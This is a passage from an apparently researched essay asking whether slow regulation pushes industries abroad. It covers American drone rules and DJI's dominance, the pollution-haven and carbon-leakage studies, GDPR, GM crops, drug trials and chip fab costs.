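In February 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, stated in *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* that nobody could fly a drone without specific authority. Companies could apply for an experimental certificate, which allowed research and crew training but no paid work, and the FAA had issued five. Hobbyists did not have to apply, because the FAA treated its 1981 advice to flyers of model aircraft as their authority. That advice asked them to stay below 400 feet and away from places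 such as schools and hospitals.

The agency also promised to study a category with lighter rules for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight. Businesses got such a category nine years later, in a general rule known as Part 107.

| Year | American flight rules | The market |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | FAA bars business flights without specific approval | DJI, a year old, makes flight controllers for model helicopters |
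| 2012 | Congress shields hobby flying from new FAA rules | DJI unveils the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone |
| 2013 | No general rule for businesses | The Phantom goes on sale |
| 2014 | First six exemptions, for film companies | DJI's revenue reaches about $500 million |
| 2015 | 1,201 exemptions by mid-August | DJI holds about 70% of the consumer market |
| 2016 | Part 107 takes effect in August | 3D Robotics stops making drones; GoPro recalls its first model |
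| 2018 | Flights beyond the pilot's sight still need a waiver | GoPro leaves the market |
| 2025 | FAA proposes a general rule for those flights | The United States blocks new foreign-made models |
| 2026 | Final rule due on 7 December | Beijing bans drone sales |

The exemptions started slowly. In September 2014 the FAA let six film and television companies fly drones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces FAA Exemptions* (2014). The number reached 44 by March 2015 and 1,201 by that August. The FAA's list, *Section 333 Authorizations Granted*, eventually had 5,541 entries. Each applicant had to petition for permission to fly a small drone for pay, in daylight, at low altitude and within sight. Part 107 later allowed roughly the same flights for anyone who passed a written test.

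Deliveries and long inspections of pipelines or power lines need flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA was due to propose a rule for these flights by September 2024 but did not do so until August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline. The head of the Commercial Drone Alliance told Commercial UAV News that the vast majority of its members could not continue their current work under the draft.

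### How the American makers lost

The leading American contender was 3D Robotics. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, founded it in 2009 with Jordi Muñoz, a young Mexican engineer. It first sold autopilot boards and kits. By early 2015 it was the largest maker of consumer drones in North America. It raised more than $125 million in total.

That April it launched the Solo to compete with DJI's Phantom. Forbes' *Behind The Crash Of 3D Robotics*, based on interviews with ten former employees, describes several mistakes. The drone's GPS sometimes failed, and some drones flew away or crashed. The gimbal, a mount that steadies the camera, reached customers two months late. The executives had committed to 60,000 drones. After less than a month of sales, they ordered another 40,000 because they counted drones shipped to shops as sold. Customers had bought about 22,000 by the end of the year.

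3D Robotics' Solo cost more than $1,700 with a gimbal and camera, while DJI cut the price of a comparable Phantom from $1,300 to $1,000. In 2016 DJI cut another Phantom model from nearly $1,000 to about $300, according to Reuters' *Consumer Drones Hit Turbulence While Commercial Markets Soar* (2016). Each Solo with its gimbal cost over $750 to make and ship, and Best Buy ended up selling the two together for $500. 3D Robotics closed its factory, cut its staff from more than 350 to about 80 and turned to software.

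The company's own leaders did not blame flight rules. DroneLife (2016) quotes an email in which the president told staff, "We made too many Solos". Geoawesome reports that Anderson told Fortune DJI had beaten the company "fair and square". In a talk published as Stanford eCorner's *How Quickly Fortunes Turn* (2018), he said that DJI "just did what we did, but did it better", and that the FAA's rules and export controls had exemptions for what his company was doing. This is strong evidence, because a founder who has lost most of his investors' money has a strong motive to blame the government if he plausibly can.

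Flight rules did not drive this company's factories out of the United States either. Its own factory was in Tijuana, Mexico, and a contract manufacturer made its Solo drone. Robohub called the unsold stock a hazard of buying products from China.

The exit of GoPro, a Californian maker of action cameras, gives the claim more support. GoPro began selling its first drone, the Karma, in October 2016 and recalled about 2,500 of them within weeks because some lost power in flight. When it left the drone market in January 2018, it cited thin margins and a "hostile regulatory environment" in Europe and the United States, which it expected to shrink future sales. This is the clearest case of an American drone maker naming regulation as a reason for quitting, but DJI stayed in the market even though the same rules limited its customers.

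### Hobby customers and business customers

The American ban did not apply to hobbyists, so drone makers did not lose those customers to it. The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) explains that Congress went further in 2012 and exempted hobby drones that met certain criteria from future FAA rules. Americans could buy a Phantom or a Solo at a shop and fly it the same day. DJI won the market for these drones. Fortune (2015) put its share at roughly 70% of a $2 billion consumer market in June 2015, more than a year before Part 107.

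Supporters of the claim can reply that business customers would have mattered more to American makers than to DJI. A surveyor or a film crew will pay thousands of dollars for a reliable drone, which suits a company that can't match Shenzhen's prices. A legal business market between 2007 and 2013, before the Phantom went on sale, might have given American makers the volume they later lacked. This can't be ruled out from sales figures, because the ban prevented those sales from happening.

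What happened after 2016 is evidence, though not decisive, against the view that slow flight rules drove drone making to China. Part 107 opened the business market that year without any new subsidy for American makers. Venture capital for drone companies fell 59% in the quarter the rule took effect, although technology funding was falling generally. DJI came to dominate business use too. In a 2025 survey of 8,056 American drone operators, 70% flew only DJI drones, Commercial UAV News reports. By 2016, however, DJI may have been too far ahead for any rule change to help its rivals, so a country that opened its business market earlier is a better test.

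### France and Parrot

France adopted rules for civil drones in 2012, four years before Part 107. Operators had to apply for certification, and some could fly up to 15 kilometres beyond the pilot's sight, according to sUAS News' *What France can teach Obama about civilian drones* (2015). The number of operators grew from 90 in 2012 to more than 2,000 within about four years, according to Poullain's *New French UAS Regulation*. sUAS News' *What the French Know About Drones That Americans Don't* (2015) counted 1,250 registered drone businesses in France when the United States had granted 44 exemptions. The French businesses did work such as mapping fields to help farmers plan their fertiliser use.

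France also had a strong drone maker, the Paris company Parrot. In 2010 it released the AR.Drone, a quadcopter that people flew with a phone, before DJI sold any ready-to-fly drone. Parrot had an early product and friendlier rules at home, the two advantages that American makers supposedly needed, but it still lost the consumer market. In January 2017 it announced about 290 job cuts in a drone business of about 840 people, and in 2019 it stopped making toy drones. It now sells mainly to professionals and armed forces.

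French rules helped French operators, and American rules held American operators back. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2015 that Canada and France allowed more commercial flying than the United States. But GAO also told Congress that year that the limits the FAA had proposed were similar to those in other countries, so the United States differed more in how fast it made rules than in how strict they were. Michael Huerta, who ran the FAA, said his agency had to move more slowly because American airspace was much busier, according to Transport Topics' *US Lags Behind Canada, France in Use of Commercial Drones*.

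Permissive rules may have helped makers of specialised drones. The eBee, a small fixed-wing drone for mapping, came from senseFly, a company in Switzerland, where businesses could also fly small drones early. Parrot bought senseFly in 2012 and later sold it to an American company now called EagleNXT, which still builds the drones in Switzerland. Any manufacturing the United States lost to its ban was probably of this kind. EagleNXT makes about 250 drones a year.

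### Four explanations of DJI's lead

DJI's defeated rivals and several analysts attribute its success to scale and suppliers. Colin Guinn, who ran DJI's American office before he joined 3D Robotics, told Forbes that a software-focused company in Silicon Valley would always struggle against a Chinese manufacturer that controlled its own factories. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, says a company can justify designing special chips and parts only if it sells enough drones to spread the cost. DroneXL quotes him as saying that China's dominance "has made it impossible for foreign companies to compete".

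Alternatives to Chinese drones can cost 5 to 10 times as much, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural service. The learning curve gives a rough idea of how much of that gap scale could explain. According to The Next Web's *The US has banned the world's best drones*, DJI makes millions of drones a year and Skydio, the largest American maker, makes thousands. If their total output to date also differs about a thousandfold, DJI is ten doublings ahead. At the 20% fall in cost per doubling that Wright found for aeroplanes, Skydio's costs would be about 9 times DJI's (1/0.8¹⁰). At the 9.2% that economists estimated for electric car batteries, they would be about 2.6 times DJI's. Scale could therefore account for most of the gap, or for only part of it if drone makers learn as slowly as battery makers. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, though, and American drones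 are often built for military buyers.

Product quality is hard to separate from scale, because DJI used its revenue to develop cameras, gimbals and obstacle avoidance. But 3D Robotics was responsible for the Solo's faults, and a better drone might have survived longer.

American industry leaders now emphasize Chinese state support. Michael Robbins, who heads the industry's trade group, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), told Commercial UAV News that subsidies let Chinese companies flood the American market and kept American firms too small to reach economies of scale. He gave no figures. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that Chinese state funds had invested in DJI in recent years, but DJI already held its lead in 2015, so those investments are unlikely to explain it. Local subsidies may have helped earlier, as they did for solar panels, but nobody has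 produced a comparable estimate for drones.

AUVSI itself once blamed American rules. In 2013 it called the lack of a regulatory structure the main obstacle to civilian drones. It was complaining about missing rules, because businesses could not fly until the FAA wrote a safety rule. DJI made much the same complaint. In *DJI on U.S. Government Drone Regulation and Fear-Based Policies*, McNabb (2020) reports that its policy chief, Brendan Schulman, called Part 107 America's "high-water mark" and said that progress had stalled since. DJI, the Chinese market leader, was also losing customers because of slow rules.

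### The tests that went abroad

Slow American rules did move test flights abroad. In December 2014 Nicholas Roy, an MIT professor who had worked with Google on drones, told Congress that even tests in remote, unpopulated places had to meet onerous requirements. Britain and Australia made allowances for flights over lightly populated areas. PBS reported that Roy thought American researchers had not yet fallen behind, but that other countries might overtake them in technology and in training engineers. At the same hearing, a Republican congressman asked why Americans could not do what Germans, French and Canadians already could, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

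Companies responded to the difference in rules by testing and launching delivery drones abroad. Google tested delivery drones in Queensland, Australia, in 2014. Amazon told the FAA that year that it would send more of its drone research abroad unless it could test outdoors in the United States, and in December 2016 it made its first drone delivery to a customer near Cambridge, England. Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016. Wing, which grew out of Google's project, opened a regular service in Canberra in 2019.

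Rules were only part of the reason for these choices. Rwandan hospitals needed blood quickly and the roads were slow, so drones were more useful there than in a typical American suburb. The companies also kept much of their work at home. Zipline, for example, continued to design and build its drones in California while it flew them in Africa.

The moves were reversible. Amazon cut much of its British drone team in 2021 and started deliveries in California and Texas the following year. Zipline and Wing now deliver in several American states under case-by-case approvals. The United States lost some years of local experience and the early benefits of the service, but American companies did not lose the technology to a rival. Testing abroad partly protected them from their own government's delays. It also shifted the risk of falling drones from Americans to Australians and Rwandans, who got the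 deliveries as well.

### The 2013 forecast

*The Economic Impact of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration in the United States* (2013), a report by the drone industry's trade group, AUVSI, predicted that opening American airspace to drones in 2015 would bring $82.1 billion in economic impact by 2025 and create 103,776 jobs, more than 34,000 of them in manufacturing within three years. AUVSI warned that each year of delay would cost the country more than $10 billion.

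AUVSI's warning that a one-year delay would cost $10 billion matches the forecast value of 2025 alone. The forecast assumed that the market would double in its second year, grow by half in the third and then grow 5% a year. Given its total of $13.7 billion for the first three years, that means about $2.3 billion in 2015, $10.1 billion in 2025 and $82.1 billion over all eleven years. A one-year delay moves each figure a year later, so the largest drops out of the total and the loss builds up over the decade. Part 107 arrived one to two years later than AUVSI had assumed, which by this method would cost $10–20 billion and leave more than $60 billion.

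The total is hard to check because it includes the money that drone workers spend in local shops. The forecast for manufacturing jobs is easier to check: AUVSI expected over 34,000 by 2017, but by then the largest American maker of consumer drones had stopped making hardware. In 2026, Skydio announced an expansion that it expects to create about 2,000 direct jobs and 3,000 at suppliers over five years, which together are less than a sixth of AUVSI's figure.

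AUVSI can fairly answer that full access never came, since Part 107 did not cover routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. That could explain why Americans bought fewer drones than it expected, but not why most of the drones they bought were Chinese. In its forecast, AUVSI counted American purchases as American manufacturing. It assumed that makers could get all their parts in the United States and would have no production problems, and it treated regulation as the main obstacle.

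### The American block on foreign drones

On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones and critical parts. Models already approved remain legal to sell and fly. Miller (2026) wrote in *America's Drone Dilemma* that the decision opened the market to American companies. It was a security measure, and the flight rules stayed the same when it took effect. If American makers now grow large, it will be hard to argue that those rules had kept them small.

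Import limits have already moved some production, though not to the United States. After Washington put a 25% tariff on Chinese drones, DJI shifted final assembly to Malaysia, according to DroneXL. In 2024, Malaysia's drone exports to the United States were worth three times China's. DJI kept its designs, suppliers and customers. The FCC's block is harder to avoid because it covers drones from every foreign country.

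Nearly a year on, American makers have announced more than they have delivered. Skydio plans to spend $3.5 billion over five years and open a factory five times the size of its present one. Unusual Machines, a Florida company, is adding shifts at its motor factory. EagleNXT is preparing its first American production line, which its chief executive thinks could help raise output five- or sixfold, to about 1,500 drones a year. The Pentagon plans to buy 300,000 small attack drones by 2028, so military orders may grow much faster than civilian ones. Skydio stopped selling to consumers in 2023.

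American drone factories still depend on Chinese parts. China makes about 99% of the battery cells in consumer and commercial drones and about 90% of the magnets in their motors, The Next Web reports. When China cut off Skydio's battery supplier in October 2024, Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Until January 2027, the FCC exempts drones with at least 65% American content by cost, and the rest could include Chinese cells and magnets.

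DJI puts its lost American revenue at about $1.5 billion and has sued over the FCC's decision. It is also fighting its place on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. In August 2026 an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider that listing (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist*).

### Strict rules in China

China regulates drone flights too. In 2018 GAO compared the United States with ten other countries, including China, and *How U.S. Drone Regulations Stack Up Against the World* (McNabb, 2018) reports that all ten regulated commercial drones and restricted flights near airports. Since 2017 Chinese owners have had to register under their real names any drone that weighs 250 grams or more. National regulations that took effect in 2024 require approval for flights in controlled airspace, which generally includes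 anything above 120 metres.

Beijing went much further on 1 May 2026, when it banned the sale and rental of drones and stopped people from bringing them into the city without permission. The city requires approval for every outdoor flight. Owners had to register with the police and pass an online exam, and inside the Sixth Ring Road nobody may keep more than three drones at one address without permission. According to The Next Web's *DJI invented the consumer drone*, staff at DJI's flagship store in the capital cleared the shelves that morning.

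These rules are far stricter than those American hobbyists faced while DJI was winning the market, and they don't restrict manufacturing. China promotes drones as part of what officials call the "low-altitude economy", and Shenzhen presents itself as the national centre for making them. DJI could accept strict rules in one city because it had sold worldwide since the first Phantom. A Chinese industry leader has suggested that other cities might copy Beijing. That would be harder for Chinese makers to absorb. Drone dealers across mainland China reported sharp falls in sales in April 2026, as customers hesitated to buy drones they might not be allowed to use.

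## What studies of other industries say about rules and relocation

People cite solar panels, batteries and drones because those industries ended up in China, so they are a biased sample. Economists have looked across whole economies for evidence that rules make industries relocate. They have mostly studied pollution rules, because rich countries have had them since the 1970s and some governments have recorded what they cost. These studies test the pollution haven hypothesis, which predicts that strict environmental rules push polluting production towards places with laxer ones.

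### When a firm would move

A firm should move when the saving from laxer rules exceeds the cost of moving. Written for one year of production, the condition is

(h − a) · C > D + r · M

C is the yearly cost of producing at home. The firm would spend shares h and a of C on complying with the rules at home and abroad, respectively. D is any other yearly disadvantage of the foreign site, such as shipping, and is negative if the site is cheaper overall. M is the one-off cost of moving, and r is the yearly return that investors could have earned on that money.

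Suppose a hypothetical factory costs $100 million a year to run and a neighboring country has no rules. Moving there would cost $60 million, or $6 million a year at a 10% return, and shipping would add $4 million a year, so the firm would have to save more than $10 million a year on compliance to justify the move. It would stay if compliance made up 2% of its costs, since moving would save only $2 million, and leave if compliance made up 20%, since moving would save $20 million.

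A firm choosing a site for an additional plant has to pay for the building anyway, so M drops out and the saving only has to exceed $4 million. New plants are therefore more sensitive to rules than existing ones, though 2% is still too little here.

A small burden can change a firm's decision when the two sites are almost equal. If lower wages abroad saved the factory $9 million a year, D would be −$5 million and the barrier to moving would be only $1 million, so the 2% rule would make the firm move. If lower wages saved it $11 million, the firm would move with or without the rule.

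A firm that relocates saves only the difference between what the two countries' rules cost it. If the rules cost 2% at home and 1.5% in the neighbouring country, it saves half a per cent. It saves nothing on a market-access rule as long as it keeps selling to the same customers.

### Pollution rules and trade

Complying with environmental rules has mostly cost manufacturers a small share of their turnover. In 2005 American manufacturers spent about 0.4% of their turnover on compliance, and paper, steel and oil refining companies spent about 1%. These figures come from *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of two decades of research that leaves out simulations and covers studies of what happened after governments adopted rules.

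"The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness," a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, concluded that strict environmental rules can reduce trade, jobs and plant openings in the short run, but that the effects are small and fall mostly on a few energy-intensive industries. Transport costs, nearby customers and skilled workers matter more to trade and to where companies invest. The review cites the pair's own study of trade among 42 countries from 1996 to 2011, which found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widened by 10%, imports rose by 0.2%.

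Researchers offer two explanations for the small effects of rules on relocation. Companies may exaggerate the threat, blaming rules for unpopular closures that had other causes. Or governments may set weaker rules for the industries most likely to leave. If the second explanation is right, the evidence is a poor guide to what happens when a government imposes strict rules on a mobile industry, because few have done so.

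Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, found a clearer effect of pollution rules on trade than most earlier researchers had. They studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Pollution control cost the average industry 1.22% of value added, the value a firm adds to the materials it buys. The share ranged from 0.025% for magazine publishers to 11.8% for producers of metals such as copper and aluminium. Pollution control is a smaller share of total costs. If a smelter spends three-quarters of its budget on ore and other purchases, 11.8% of value added is about 3% of its total costs.

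A simple comparison of industries hides the effect of pollution rules on trade. The United States tended to import relatively clean goods from Mexico, probably because Mexico's advantage was in labour-intensive work, so Levinson and Taylor compared each industry with itself over time. When rules close the dirtiest factories, the average cost of pollution control in the rest of the industry falls, which makes the rules look lighter than they are. To get around this, they predicted each industry's costs from changes, such as rising incomes, in the states where it was concentrated in 1977.

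Levinson and Taylor (2008) estimate that a 1% rise in an industry's pollution control costs increased net imports by 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. For the average industry, rising costs accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade over the decade. An earlier version of the paper, from 2004, put the figure at more than half for the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest. In the 2008 version, a simpler calculation for the 20 industries whose costs rose most, by an average of 2.7% of value added, puts it at roughly a quarter for trade with Mexico and half for trade with Canada. The economists warn that applying an average effect to extreme cases may be inaccurate.

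The clearest evidence that stricter rules push production abroad comes from the recycling of old car batteries. In 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air to a tenth of the old level. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2021) that airborne lead then fell sharply near the affected American plants, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and Mexican recyclers increased production relative to comparable industries. Birth outcomes worsened within two miles of the Mexican plants, compared with areas slightly farther away.

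Battery recycling was relatively easy to move because lead is the same product wherever a plant recovers it, trucks can carry old batteries over the border, and Mexico already had recycling plants. The rule still protected people living near American plants, but part of the harm moved to Mexican families.

### Leakage under Europe's carbon market

Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies trade the permits, so emissions have a price. If factories respond by moving production abroad, their emissions warm the climate just as much.

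Studies of the early years of the EU's carbon market found little sign of this. The economists Colmer, Martin, Muûls and Wagner compared French manufacturers in the scheme with similar firms outside it. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, a summary by the asset manager Mirova, reports that firms in the scheme cut emissions by 14–16% with no detectable fall in output or jobs. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports a 10% cut in emissions between 2005 and 2012, with insignificant or positive economic effects.

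A multinational can shift production between plants it already owns, so it should be among the first to relocate. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, tracked the regional emissions of 1,122 companies, 261 of them in the EU's emissions trading scheme. They found no shift of emissions from Europe to the rest of the world, even within energy-intensive companies. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* reports that researchers using the German central bank's confidential records on foreign investment likewise found no increase in such investment due to the scheme for the vast majority of German firms.

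But permits cost under €10 a tonne for most of the years from 2012 to 2017, and manufacturers received many of them free. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues concluded only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. Permits have cost far more since 2021, and some newer findings are less reassuring.

Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found that when a multinational's European operations faced higher carbon prices, emissions from its African subsidiaries rose. These companies also cut investment in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed the same, which is consistent with shifting production abroad. These findings do not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because an increase that is large for plants in Africa may be too small to show up in a multinational's worldwide emissions. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental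 policy and investment location*, estimate that firms that use a lot of energy, or cannot easily switch to cleaner fuels, are more likely to invest outside the scheme.

The size of the gap between countries' rules may matter more than whether a gap exists. In a model that TU Dresden (2025) describes, the most productive companies move the dirtier parts of their work to countries with lower carbon taxes. Wages there rise, which makes cutting emissions more expensive relative to polluting, so the relocated production becomes even dirtier. Global emissions still fall if the tax gap is small, but if it is large, emissions can rise more abroad than they fall at home (leakage above 100%).

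*The EU emissions trading system works but most industrial decarbonisation is still* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports a survey of more than 300 manufacturers in the scheme. Over 94% said that moving production abroad to avoid climate rules was not part of their strategy, and fewer than 2% planned to relocate in the next five years. However, 38% had cut output to cope with higher energy and carbon costs, which the survey does not separate. Foreign rivals can take those sales without any European plant moving. Only about 15% of the firms approached took part, and firms that had already closed could not answer. Only about 40% were net buyers of permits, so most had yet to face the full carbon price.

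The free permits began to shrink in January 2026. The EU is replacing them with a charge on the carbon in some imported goods, which makes the carbon price work more like a market-access rule. A steelmaker that left Europe would pay a similar price when it sold there. Bruegel notes that the charge does not protect European exporters in foreign markets. Bundesbank's *Climate policy is costly for firms* (2026) reports that recent changes in EU carbon pricing did measurable but apparently manageable harm to regulated firms' financial performance.

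### Rules that slowed innovation

A rule can also reduce innovation among firms that stay. Many French labour rules start to apply when a company has 50 employees, including duties to share profits with staff. The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that the share of firms filing patents dropped sharply just below that threshold. Firms just below it also increased their patenting less than others when demand for their products rose, since growing would have brought them under the rules.

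The economists concluded that the rules worked like a tax on growth and reduced French innovation. They found a loss in small improvements but no similar fall in radical inventions. This is good evidence for the burden premise. Supporters of looser rules can fairly say that relocation studies miss this kind of loss, because the companies never left France. But the damage came largely from the sudden jump in requirements at 50 employees, and a government could make that increase more gradual without giving up the protections.

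Studies of the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, found signs that it held back young technology firms. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date, and found that EU deals became fewer and smaller relative to American ones. The study covered only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison counts that money twice, as a loss for Europe and a gain for America.

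Rebecca Janßen and three co-authors found that many apps left Google's Play store when the GDPR took effect and that fewer new ones arrived. A count of apps does not measure what people gained in privacy.

The GDPR is a market-access rule, so an app developer could not avoid it by moving from Berlin to Boston. Developers had to comply, withdraw their apps from Europe or abandon them. Europeans lost some products and investment because of the law, but these studies do not show that it drove existing firms abroad.

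### Crops and drug trials

European rules on genetically modified crops did drive some business away. The EU must approve each crop before farmers can plant it, and it took more than a decade to approve Amflora, a potato that the German chemical company BASF developed for industrial starch. In January 2012, less than two years after the approval, BASF announced that it would move its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina, stop developing crops solely for European farmers, and cut about 140 jobs in Europe.

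BASF blamed the move on a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians, so faster approvals alone might not have kept the unit in Europe. The company moved towards farmers in North and South America who would buy the seeds, and kept some research in Berlin and Ghent. Europe still imports millions of tonnes of genetically modified soy each year to feed livestock, so the restrictions on planting pushed seed development and cultivation abroad without keeping the crops out of Europe's food supply.

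Early drug trials are easier to move than factories. In the United States, a company must send laboratory results and manufacturing details to the Food and Drug Administration, then wait 30 days before giving a new drug to its first volunteers. In Australia, a hospital ethics committee reviews most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. Small companies there can also claim back up to 43.5% of their research costs. In China, doctors can start some early studies with their hospital's approval, before the company applies to the national regulator.

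The inequality shows why such rules matter so much to a small company. Suppose a biotech firm spends $1 million a month on salaries and rent, and preparing the American application takes six months longer. The delay costs $6 million, which could be more than the cost of the trial. M is close to zero because the firm hires a hospital and a contractor instead of building anything.

Since 2025 American politicians and drug companies have argued over whether to copy these systems. In April of that year the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, warned that China was overtaking the United States and called for simpler regulation and at least $15 billion in spending. Supporters of faster approval can cite Australia, a democracy that accepts lighter review at this stage. But Australia also subsidizes trials through its refund, and China has lower costs and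 large hospitals that recruit patients quickly. Negotiating contracts with American hospitals can take longer than the FDA's 30-day review, and relaxing the FDA's rules would not shorten those negotiations.

Companies that test drugs abroad still need the FDA's approval to sell them in the United States. In 2022 the agency declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug that Eli Lilly wanted to sell there, after its advisers objected that the main trial had taken place only in China.

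### Whether good rules raise innovation

Some defenders of regulation argue that rules can strengthen the firms that obey them. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) traces this idea to the Harvard Business School professor Michael Porter, who proposed it in the early 1990s. The weak version of the Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental rules spur innovation, and the strong version adds that the innovation saves firms more than the rules cost them.

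The weak version, that rules prompt innovation, has good support. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite a study in which companies in the EU carbon market increased their low-carbon innovation by 30% relative to a control group. Some of this innovation replaces other research, though. Carmakers that developed more electric and hybrid technology in response to high fuel prices did so almost entirely by doing less work on combustion engines. Dechezleprêtre and Sato found little support for the strong version, because innovation reduced the cost of the rules but on average did not cover it.

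Abiri writes that a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier research, covered 58 studies and confirmed that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". His footnote cites Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), which covers 103 publications and more than 2,000 estimates. That paper measures productivity and competitiveness, not innovation. The estimates varied widely, and the most likely result was no statistically significant effect in either direction.

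Cohen and Tubb give Abiri some support. They found that positive effects were more likely for whole states, regions or countries than for single firms or industries. They consider this consistent with the strong version of the hypothesis, though that is much weaker than confirming it. A country can gain if better firms replace those that a rule closes, even though the closed firms lose. The OECD calls the evidence on the hypothesis inconclusive. That evidence gives no good reason to expect a safety rule to pay for itself, or to assume that every rule makes a country less competitive.

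### What size of burden moves an activity

Firms tolerate stricter rules when avoiding them means moving farther. In New York State in the 1980s, counties under strict air pollution rules attracted nearly 63% fewer relocating plants than other counties, according to a study that Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite. A firm could move to the next county and keep its customers and many of its workers. Shifts abroad were much smaller. American multinationals based in strictly regulated counties increased their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

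American trade data suggest that compliance costs of roughly 1% of a factory's value added have effects that are hard to separate from other influences on trade, while an increase of 2 or 3 percentage points can matter in industries that sell standard goods across a nearby border. Even then, companies rarely move heavy plants that need expensive equipment, though they may cut output or build their next plant elsewhere. In the 1990s, for example, American clean air rules added $5–10 million to the cost of building a cement plant without raising the cost of running one, which protected existing producers from new competitors.

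Companies move testing abroad more because of delays than because of fees, and a delay of a few months can be enough. Outright restrictions on a product have the strongest effect on relocation, since no amount of spending on compliance lets a company sell it at home. Developers then move to where their customers are, as BASF did. Businesses that serve local customers under market-access rules rarely gain by moving, so those rules instead lead to higher prices and to companies withdrawing products or never launching them.

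## What decides where chips and AI computing power are located

Training and running AI models requires chip factories and data centres to house the chips. The history of solar and battery factories is a better guide to these costly, immovable buildings than to the companies that write AI software.

### Design, fabrication and packaging

Engineers design a chip by arranging billions of tiny switches called transistors. A fabrication plant, or fab, then builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon, and a packaging plant cuts up the discs and connects the finished pieces. AI chips need especially advanced packaging because they are placed next to stacks of fast memory. These stages can happen in different countries. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and much of the memory comes from SK Hynix in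 South Korea.

Chip companies used to design and make their own products. TSMC, which started in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips, made only chips that other companies had designed. As each generation of factory became more expensive, fewer companies could fill one with their own orders, while TSMC could spread the cost over hundreds of customers. Many American firms chose to design chips and leave manufacturing to others. In South Korea, Samsung and the company that became SK Hynix concentrated instead on memory chips, a standard product in which large producers have the lowest costs, and the government helped them borrow cheaply.

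Suppliers then settled near the fabs. Some makers of rare gases and special chemicals have to be close to their customers, and several Taiwanese suppliers planned plants in Arizona after TSMC decided to build there.

American companies have kept designing and selling chips, taking 45–50% of world chip revenue for 30 years, according to *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2020). But the share of the world's manufacturing capacity in the United States fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2020. American capacity grew by about 7% a year over that period while world capacity grew by about 11%, which is enough to explain the whole fall (37% × (1.07/1.11)³⁰ ≈ 12%). The share fell mostly because companies built their new fabs elsewhere and Asian manufacturers grew faster, not because American plants closed and reopened in Asia.

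### What a factory costs over ten years

Varas and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) compared the ten-year cost of owning the same chip factory in different countries. They included land, construction, equipment and running costs, minus government incentives such as grants and tax breaks. A factory for advanced processors costs about $20 billion to build and equip. An American factory cost about 30% more over the ten years than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37–50% more than one in China.

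Government incentives accounted for 40–70% of the cost gap, depending on the country and the type of chip. Labour and utilities accounted for 15–40%, and construction and other capital costs for 15–20%. If a fab costs $25 billion over ten years in Taiwan and $32.5 billion in the United States, incentives would explain $3 billion to $5.3 billion of the $7.5 billion difference.

BCG published the study jointly with the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for nearly all American chip sales. Those members stood to receive the subsidies that the study modelled. It predicted that a $50 billion programme would bring 19 new fabs to the United States within a decade, compared with 9 without one. The association therefore had a reason to emphasise subsidies. It would also have gained from blaming regulation, but the study does not list the cost of complying with rules as a separate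 item. The study also included a survey of chip companies on what mattered most when they chose a site. The top five answers were nearby plants and suppliers, skilled workers, protection of intellectual property, labour costs and government incentives. Only six companies rated the countries on these points, so the ratings are rough.

Rules could still account for part of the gap, since slow permitting makes construction more expensive. Varas and colleagues mention that South Korea offers chipmakers faster procedures and eased regulations along with land and utilities. The figures are also out of date, as BCG reported by 2023 that fab economics had "materially shifted" since its first study.

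### Permits and construction time

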